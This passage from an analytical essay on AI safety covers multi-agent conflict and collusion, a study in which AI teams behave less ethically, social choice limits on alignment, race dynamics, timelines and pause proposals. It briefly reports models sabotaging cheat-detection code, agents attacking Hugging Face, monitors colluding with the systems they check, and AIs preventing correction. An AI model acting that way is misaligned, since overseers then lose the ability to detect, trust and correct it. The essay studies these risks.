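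The companies can do better if they expect to meet again. Suppose that after each season there is a probability δ of another one, and that each AI fishes lightly until the other fishes heavily, then fishes heavily for ever. Keeping to this arrangement earns an average total of 3/(1 − δ), while breaking it earns 5 now and δ/(1 − δ) later. Keeping to it is at least as good when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 1/2.

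Cooperation can therefore last if the chance of another season is at least 50%. But it isn't guaranteed, because if both AIs always fish heavily, neither gains by being the only one to stop.

AIs may also be able to make agreements that people can't. Two programs could read each other's code, and each could fish lightly only if the other was an exact copy. Neither owner would then gain by switching programs. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses new kinds of commitment and transparency like this, but notes that most results are still theoretical. The ability to make binding commitments could also make extortion easier, because an AI could commit to carrying out a threat.

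Hammond and colleagues group the dangers into three kinds of failure. In a conflict, as in the fishing example, AIs with different goals fail to reach an outcome that would have been better for all of them. In miscoordination, AIs fail even though they want the same thing. In collusion, they cooperate when people want them to compete or to check each other.

One experiment demonstrated miscoordination between two copies of GPT-3.5 controlling simulated cars. One copy had learned the American convention of pulling over to the right for an ambulance, and the other an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Each convention works well if everyone follows it, but the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 scenarios, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training.

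Hammond and colleagues also cite experiments on conflict. Piatti and others had 15 language models manage shared resources, such as the fish in a lake. Even the best models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. Rivera and others ran a simulation in which AI agents controlled eight countries. All five models they tested showed some form of escalation, even from a neutral start.

These models are old, and newer ones might manage a lake much better. But capability can also make selfishness easier. Hammond and colleagues imagine an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. People rarely do this because it is too much trouble, but it would be little trouble for an AI.

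Training AIs to be more cooperative could make collusion worse. A cooperative disposition would help the two fishing companies, but it might also lead an AI to overlook misconduct by a system it is monitoring. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were already cooperating in ways that nobody wanted. Developers need AIs that cooperate for their owners' benefit but refuse to conspire against them. Hammond and colleagues list detecting and preventing collusion as open research directions.

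### Organisations of agents

A company that deploys several AIs for one purpose might hope they would catch each other's mistakes. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving the same tasks to single agents and to teams. Each team consisted of copies of one model in different roles, such as manager, specialist and intern.

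In ten of the 12 tasks, the AI acted as a business consultancy. The researchers based these tasks on real cases in which American regulators had accused companies of breaking the law. In one, a regional bank wants to increase its profits, which the lender Countrywide had tried to do with discriminatory loans. In the other two tasks, the AI wrote software. One program was to recommend news on a site where false stories attract more views. The other was to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, where treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one.

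The business and ethics scores both run from 0 to 1. For the consultancy tasks, the ethics score measures how well a proposal follows the published principles that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. For the software tasks, the score reflects how much misinformation the system recommends or how many sepsis cases it misses. The table gives the teams' average score minus the single agents' average score.

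| Task | Business score, Opus 4.1 | Ethics score, Opus 4.1 | Ethics score, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.55 | −0.48 | −0.05 |
| News recommendations | +0.09 | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 | −0.01 |

With Opus 4.1, teams did better than single agents on business goals and worse on ethics in all three settings. The ethics difference arose partly because single agents refused more tasks, and a refusal received a perfect ethics score, but refusals accounted for only about 22% of the difference in the consultancy tasks. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which came from teams also found the teams' proposals less ethical, giving them an average score of 0.38, compared with 0.72 for those from single agents.

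The records of the teams' work suggest two causes. First, managers split up each task, and agents with a narrow job, such as financial projections, didn't consider the ethics of the whole task. Second, agents that noticed a problem failed to change the result. In the consultancy, other agents ignored those that objected and dropped them from later emails. In one run of the news task, an agent proposed a plan that maximised misinformation, and a second agent, which had itself designed a more balanced system, approved the plan without comment.

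The ethics gap between single agents and teams varies by model. Upgrading to Opus 4.5 almost eliminated it in two of the three settings. In the third, single agents and teams improved equally, so the gap stayed the same. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap in the two GPT models they tested, though GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores whether it worked alone or in a team.

Großmann cites this study to support his claim that alignment does not compose, meaning that a group of aligned systems isn't necessarily aligned as a group. He acknowledges that none of the studies he cites established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. This limitation is important because an agent that stops considering ethics when it gets a narrow task had a flaw before it joined the team. The results with Opus 4.5 suggest that developers can sometimes fix the team by fixing its individual agents.

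The fishing example avoids this limitation because it assumes both AIs are perfectly faithful. It shows that AIs can each be aligned with their owners without being aligned as a group when the owners' interests conflict. Perfectly aligned AIs that serve the same owner wouldn't conflict, but they could still fail to coordinate, as the two conventions for ambulances illustrate. In either case, testing the individual AIs can't show that the group is safe, so people have to test the group itself. They don't yet know which results would carry over to groups with other members, roles or means of communication.

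### Whose values count

A single AI managing the lake for both companies could prevent overfishing, but someone would have to tell it how to share the catch. Any AI that serves many people faces a version of this problem. Suppose three people rank three ways for a chatbot to handle a divisive political question.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Give an opinion | Present both sides | Decline |
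| Ben | Present both sides | Decline | Give an opinion |
| Chloe | Decline | Give an opinion | Present both sides |

Two of the three people prefer giving an opinion to presenting both sides, two prefer presenting both sides to declining to answer, and two prefer declining to giving an opinion. These majority preferences form a cycle, so whichever policy the developers choose, two of the three people would prefer the same alternative to it.

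The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. When there are at least three options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking and also meet these conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
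- No one person's ranking always decides the group's.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield infer that some collective judgement about which values to pursue is unavoidable, and that the result will always be misaligned with some people's values. Großmann cites Peter Eckersley, who used impossibility theorems from social choice theory to argue in 2018 that no single objective can satisfy every reasonable requirement. Großmann also cites Ge and others (2024), who showed that standard ways of combining people's preferences into a reward function can violate basic consistency conditions.

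A reward model gives each option a single number, which can lose information about what people prefer. The preferences of the three people above form a perfect cycle, so the best fit gives all three options the same number. The chatbot would then learn that people are indifferent between the options, although in every pair two of the three people prefer the same one.

Arrow's theorem covers only rules that use rankings alone, so it doesn't show that serving many people reasonably well is impossible. If people also report how strongly they feel, a rule can take this into account, but someone must decide how to compare the strength of different people's feelings. Designers can also give up one of the theorem's conditions, as every voting system does. The theorem implies that developers can't avoid such choices by treating combining preferences as purely technical.

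A second obstacle is the amount of communication that agreement requires. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025), Nayebi considers N agents, both people and AIs, who must come to agree about M objectives to within an error of ε. He argues that in the worst case they must exchange a number of bits that grows at least as fast as

M × N² × log(1/ε),

no matter how intelligent they are. Agreeing on ten million separate objectives would then take a million times as much communication as agreeing on ten.

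The growth with N² is less convincing. Nayebi obtains it by adding up the minimum communication needed for every pair of agents, as though no message could serve more than one pair. In his example, each agent holds a number and they all have to agree on the total. A coordinator could collect the numbers and send back the total, and communication would then grow only slightly faster than N. The growth with the number of objectives doesn't depend on adding up pairs in this way. Nayebi concludes that people should agree on a short list of priorities rather than try to encode all human values. He also proves that when there are many possible situations and limited data, rare but very harmful cases will escape notice, so people should concentrate their oversight where safety is most at stake.

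Another response is to seek agreement on how to decide instead of on what to value. Gabriel (2020) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that the main task is to find fair principles that people can endorse on reflection despite their moral disagreements, rather than to discover true moral principles. In *A Matter of Principle*, Gabriel (2025) adds that aiming for an AI that is "helpful, honest and harmless" gives too little guidance when several parties have a stake in what it does. Großmann reports that Gabriel and Geoff Keeling would align AI with principles produced by a fair process.

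Großmann is right that someone must define the fair process, but this doesn't rule such a process out. People who disagree about policy often accept the result of an election or a trial because they accept the procedure, so agreement on a procedure may be easier to reach. Arrow's theorem still applies if the procedure has to rank options using only people's rankings, and the procedure's designers would have to say which of the theorem's conditions they are giving up. They would also have to decide who takes part, since an AI company's products affect people who don't use them and people in countries where the company has no office. Even a procedure that everyone accepted would need some way to make developers follow its results.

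### When developers race

Each developer also has to decide how much time to spend on safety while others are trying to finish first. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of this choice. It has the following assumptions:

- There are n teams, and the first to build a powerful AI wins outright.
- Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins.
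- The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.
- For each team, its own success is worth 1 and a disaster is worth 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The number μ measures how much capability matters compared with taking risks. When μ is small, a weak team can overtake a strong one by dropping its precautions.

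The teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount x, its chance of winning rises by x/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the gain is xse/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and it has now made that win more dangerous, which costs x/n. Gain and cost are equal when

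s = μ/(en),

or when s reaches its maximum of 1.

With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Each team's expected result is then 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had taken every precaution. As in the fishing example, both teams would gain from restraint, but each has a reason to abandon it.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. The table applies their formulas to four cases.

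| Teams, n | Enmity, e | Importance of capability, μ | Disaster risk if teams know no one's capability | If each knows only its own | If all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Lower enmity between teams reduces the risk, and more teams usually increase it. Surprisingly, teams are always safest when they don't know anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak will take large risks because it has little chance of winning otherwise. When everyone's capability is public, a leader with a close rival cuts its precautions to stay ahead. But more knowledge doesn't always increase the risk. In the last row, where taking risks matters more than capability and enmity is moderate, the teams are safer if they know everyone's capability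 than if each knows only its own.

This result complicates policy. Developers can tell from public test scores roughly how close their rivals are, and in this model that knowledge often makes a race more dangerous. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can hinder trust, which the teams would need in order to agree on more safety than the race produces.

Some of the model's omissions may make it too pessimistic. Real developers release one AI system after another, so they can respond to what their rivals do, and repeated contact can sustain cooperation. Governments can impose standards, and customers may prefer a more reliable product, in which case safety work could help a company compete. Other omissions make the model too optimistic. Its teams know exactly how much risk they are taking, whereas a real team might believe its safety level is 0.9 when it is 0.5.

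The events of 2026 don't settle whether laboratories behave like the teams in the model. The lapses behind the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic may have been due to haste, but UK AISI, which isn't competing to build AI, also had lapses. Anthropic published the results of its search for misconduct by its own models, and several of its researchers worked on the study of AI teams. That is more than a company with no interest in safety would do, but it is still compatible with the model, in which teams in a race usually take some precautions, though fewer than would be best for all of them.

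A better test would compare how much safety work a developer does when a rival is close behind and when it has a comfortable lead. Researchers would need to know how long each company tested each model, what problems it found, and which it left unfixed at release.

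## Can the missing knowledge be gained in time?

A race between developers is more dangerous when a lot of safety research is left to do. Nobody knows how much is left, but in 2026 an AI safety researcher made a rough estimate by comparing the field's work so far with the work that went into steam engines and rockets.

### How much work remains

The estimate counts person-years, where one person-year is one person working full time for a year.

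| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| AI safety, 2001 to early 2026 | 3,600 to 27,000 |
| Making steam engines reasonably safe, about 1700 to 1900 | 15,000 to 30,000 |
| Rocketry, from the first theory to the end of the Apollo programme | about 3.5 million |

Steam-engine safety had taken about 3,600 person-years of work by 1870, when engineers had good safety valves but physicists were still working out thermodynamics. Rocketry had taken about as many by 1945, when a V-2 could carry a warhead 200 miles. The researcher thinks AI safety is further along than rocketry was then, but probably not as far along as steam safety was in 1870. On this view, aligning a superintelligence is harder than making steam engines safe but easier than reaching the Moon, and the work is 10% to 20% done.

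If the field has done about 10,000 person-years of work, near the middle of the range, then 40,000 to 90,000 remain. Finishing that work in three years would take 13,000 to 30,000 full-time researchers, who would do more work each year than the field did in its first 25 years.

These numbers are weakly supported. The effort figures came from AI models. One of Claude's estimates for AI safety was 5,300 to 8,700 person-years and one of ChatGPT's was 12,000 to 26,000, and the researcher found no clear reason for the difference. The figure of 10% to 20% is a personal judgement about a problem whose full size nobody knows. Leahy, who expects a safe system to take generations, would presumably put it much lower.

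Some problems also need a new idea, and person-years measure only labour. Mathematicians have spent only 3,000 to 6,000 person-years, estimated by the same method, on the P versus NP question, which is still open. Steam engineers also had the advantage of learning from two centuries of explosions.

### How much time there may be

Capability is easier to measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report METR's latest results on time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. The longest was about one hour in March 2025. By November 2026 the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. That is a factor of

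2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10

each year. Two more years at this rate would turn 27 hours into 2,700, which is more than a working year.

Irving told 80,000 Hours that he thinks superintelligence will most likely arrive within two to three years. AI is currently best at tasks that a computer can mark automatically, such as programming and mathematics. He expects companies to improve it at vaguer tasks by steadily collecting data, partly from how customers use their products, and by using models to turn existing records of human work into training exercises. He thinks AI is behind on these tasks, but not by years.

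AI is also speeding up its own development. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR concluded capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the increase to AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check these conclusions.

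Other evidence suggests a longer wait. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such extrapolations with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times OpenAI's real one and 41 times Google's. If real horizons also doubled every 3.6 months, a gap of that size would mean a delay of only about a year and a half. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations predict, which would make the delay keep growing.

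Forecasters have made mistakes in both directions. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisits a forecast, made seven weeks earlier, that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026. One model had already reached about 12 hours, so the forecast looked much too low. But the uncertainty range for that measurement was 5 to 66 hours, and the 27 hours measured in November, though on different tasks, is close to the original forecast.

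Irving admits that superintelligence could take 10 or 20 years, and hopes it will. Progress could be slow because long, loosely defined jobs, such as running a company, leave few records suitable for training. He regrets that nobody publishes a curve of progress on such work, since it would help settle how long superintelligence will take.

### Whether AI can do the research

A few years might be enough if AI did most of the research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models direct research on eight open-ended AI problems, including how to make models resist hostile prompts. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI programmer carried them out. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt on each problem served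 as the standard.

Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Each of its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a person. The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

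Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas in 540 of the models' submissions and found no component that wasn't already in the published literature. The human experts' submissions had none either, so the comparison doesn't show that people are more inventive, at least in projects this short.

All eight problems came with a quick, reliable score, which safety research usually lacks. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four of the problems, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four problems are too few to rule out chance, but one would expect a drop if models depend on clear feedback.

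TasteVal gave the models their problems. Models seem to be weaker at choosing what to work on:

- Anthropic tested whether models could pick which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers preferred. Claude Fable 5 was right 60% of the time and other human researchers 77%, where guessing would give 50%.
- METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).
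- Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better political science studies than a leading scholar's published work, but mostly failed to pick better questions.
- *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals with papers that researchers went on to publish. Models found the broad directions fairly well and fell well short on concrete approaches.

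The last two results support different conclusions. One explanation is that a study can be well designed without being one other researchers would choose to do. Agreement with researchers is also a doubtful standard in a young field. In Anthropic's test, labels based on researchers' first impressions matched other researchers' choices only 53% of the time.

### Resolution's bet on theory

Irving thinks AI could speed up theoretical work on alignment more than experimental work. A computer can check a proof, so developers can train models to find proofs and reject the wrong ones automatically. An experiment needs computing time, and someone has to judge what its result means.

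His organisation, Resolution, plans to spend heavily on automation as well as on human teams. It has six initial research areas:

- learning theory, the mathematics of what a system learns from its data
- scalable oversight
- complexity theory, which studies how much computation a problem requires
- personas
- agent foundations, the theory of idealised agents
- philosophy

Irving doesn't expect all six to succeed. Success could mean showing, in a simplified setting, that one training method fails and another works. Companies could then test this on their own models. He says the companies do hardly any theory because experiments have served them so well.

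But if the simplified setting omits something that matters in real systems, AI could produce thousands of correct theorems that don't make anyone safer. People have to judge which settings are realistic, and models are worst at that kind of judgement. Irving's argument applies least to philosophy, because no program can check whether a philosophical argument is sound.

### Whether people can trust the results

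Using AI for alignment research means relying on systems that may themselves be misaligned. In an Anthropic training experiment, models that had learned to cheat also tried to sabotage code for detecting cheating. A model could also do damage without attempting sabotage, by producing the findings its supervisors hope for, since people approve convincing errors.

How much trust people need depends on the kind of result. They need very little for a proof that a small program can check. They can repeat an experiment, preferably with another company's model, though models trained on similar data may make the same mistake. They need the most trust for an argument that a method will keep working on systems more capable than any that exist. This is the conclusion they most want to reach, but no test can confirm it in advance.

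Careful checking limits how much time AI can save. If people must do a fraction h of the work themselves and AI does the rest s times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s).

If h is one fifth, the factor stays below 5 however fast the AI is. On the rough estimate above, people would still have 8,000 to 18,000 person-years of work to do. AI also speeds up capability research, where success is easier to measure and developers need to do less checking. If AI speeds up capability research more than safety research, safety research falls further behind even though it moves faster than before.

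### Whether the first serious failure is final

Steam engineers could learn from explosions because, after each one, other people were still alive and in charge of the remaining engines. OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI could learn from the incidents of July 2026 for the same reason. If an AI gained enough power to prevent correction, nobody could apply the lesson of that failure.

Many people hope there will be chances to step in before this happens. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) calls this the "Checkpoints for Intervention" argument. The argument depends on early failures that people notice, understand and respond to in time. The incidents of 2026 partly met these conditions, but one of Anthropic's went undiscovered for seven months.

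Early failures must also resemble later ones closely enough that fixing them helps prevent the later ones. Irving sees no reason why a model that cheats in small ways would start behaving well once it could do something much worse. If he is right, small failures are useful warnings, and a fix that only removes the visible cheating would be dangerous because it would remove the warning without fixing the cause.

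### The case against partial safety

Some philosophers argue that safety work can do harm by postponing the first failure. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, imagine a climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall but will let her climb higher first, so giving it to her would be wrong. Their argument about AI has the same structure:

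1. AI will at some point cause a serious failure, for instance one that kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the result to be.
3. Safety measures make AI more powerful, on average, by the time it first fails.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

To see what the conclusion depends on, suppose developers build ten generations of AI, each with the same chance of failing. A failure in the first generation does 1 unit of damage, and the damage from a failure doubles with each generation.

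| Chance of failure in each generation | Chance of at least one failure | Expected damage if the first failure ends development | Expected damage if development continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 5 | 512 |
| 10% | 65% | 45 | 102 |
| 1% | 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 1 | 1 |

If the first failure ends development, reducing the risk from 50% to 10% makes the expected damage nine times worse. In that case, safety work helps overall only if it gets the risk below about 0.5%. If development continues after a failure, every improvement helps. The argument against partial safety is therefore strongest if a small disaster would lead the world to stop development, but nobody knows whether it would.

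Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne discuss three replies, including the optimistic one that safety will improve faster than danger grows. They answer that safety always depends on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect safety requires great precision, which destruction does not. They add that even if safety and danger were evenly matched, chance would at some point put danger ahead. These are good reasons to expect difficulty, but they don't establish the first premise, which is that failure is certain.

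The paper uses "holists" for those who look beyond the first failure, for example to what people would learn from it. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne answer that the same reasoning applies to every later climb. They admit they have no decisive answer to someone who thinks one serious accident would end all climbing.

A third group favours mitigation, or limiting the damage when a failure comes. The paper doubts that mitigation can keep up, but it allows that some measures both prevent failures and reduce their damage. Securing hospitals and power grids would be similar, since it limits what a failing AI can do without making the AI more capable. The argument also doesn't count against halting AI development, which would limit how capable AI becomes and so how much damage a failure could do.

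Tamlyn Hunt, a philosopher at the University of California, Santa Barbara, calls for a worldwide pause in Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*. Hunt thinks that a superintelligence would exploit any gap in its safeguards, however small, and that imperfect safety research encourages developers to continue because they believe someone will find a solution. Jan Leike replied that nothing in the real world is perfect, and that solutions are either good enough or not. Yampolskiy thinks control is impossible, but he told Hunt that safety research might raise the chance of success from 1% to 2%, which would be worthwhile.

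Safety research can make AI more useful, which is a reason to choose safety projects carefully. Training on human ratings, a method alignment researchers helped develop, turned chatbots into successful products. By contrast, research on detecting hidden goals gives developers less help in building a stronger model, and it could give them evidence that they should stop.

### Proposals to buy time

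If the work can't go much faster, people could try to gain more time for it by slowing AI development. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the right time to slow down is now, or some time in the past. Even a pause of a few months could let developers use safer training methods that are two to ten times slower, which makes them too slow to use in a race. He thinks agreement among fewer than ten people, including company heads and national leaders, might be enough for a slowdown.

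Four proposals differ mainly in how long they would delay superintelligence and what would end the delay. The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence (October 2025) calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. This puts the burden of proof on developers. The statement doesn't specify who would decide that a consensus exists, how anyone would enforce the ban, or where permitted AI ends and superintelligence begins. The missing boundary matters because developers may not know in advance how capable their next model will be.

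The open letter Pacing the Frontier (July 2026), signed by more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, makes the more modest request that the American government support an international effort to create tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories have first-hand knowledge of the work, and such tools would make any later agreement easier to enforce. But the tools would not slow development by themselves, and they might arrive too late if Irving's forecast is right.

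Dario Amodei's We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2 (November 2026) proposes legislation for the leading American companies. The legislation would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competitors. That is a reasonable worry about any rule a leading company proposes, and exempting small developers would partly address it.

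The length of the wait is a bigger weakness. Ninety days is less than the time METR's time horizon takes to double. Even 10,000 full-time safety researchers would do only about 2,500 person-years of work in that time. The wait would be more useful for testing a particular model than for doing the missing research, though it would recur with each much stronger model.

MIRI expects extinction on the present course and wants a much more drastic response. Its researchers have proposed a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would limit the computing power used to train AI and track AI chips. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, the AI company Mechanize objects that MIRI's Yudkowsky and Soares support their case with parables and offer no theory that data could refute. This is a fair objection to their confidence but a weaker one to a halt, since people could also want a halt because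 they are uncertain.

The practical objections are more serious. Irving expects progress to continue more slowly during a pause, and thinks a treaty would need human inspectors and would affect some companies more than others. A halt would also delay the medical and economic benefits of stronger AI. Irving accepts that delay because he thinks people have barely begun to use the models they already have, and would go on finding new uses for ten years.

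During a halt, safety researchers would not get stronger AI assistants, but they could keep using the current ones, which already run experiments and find proofs. On the rough estimate above, 10,000 full-time researchers would need four to nine years to finish the work without AI help. If AI did four-fifths of the work, they would need about one to two years.
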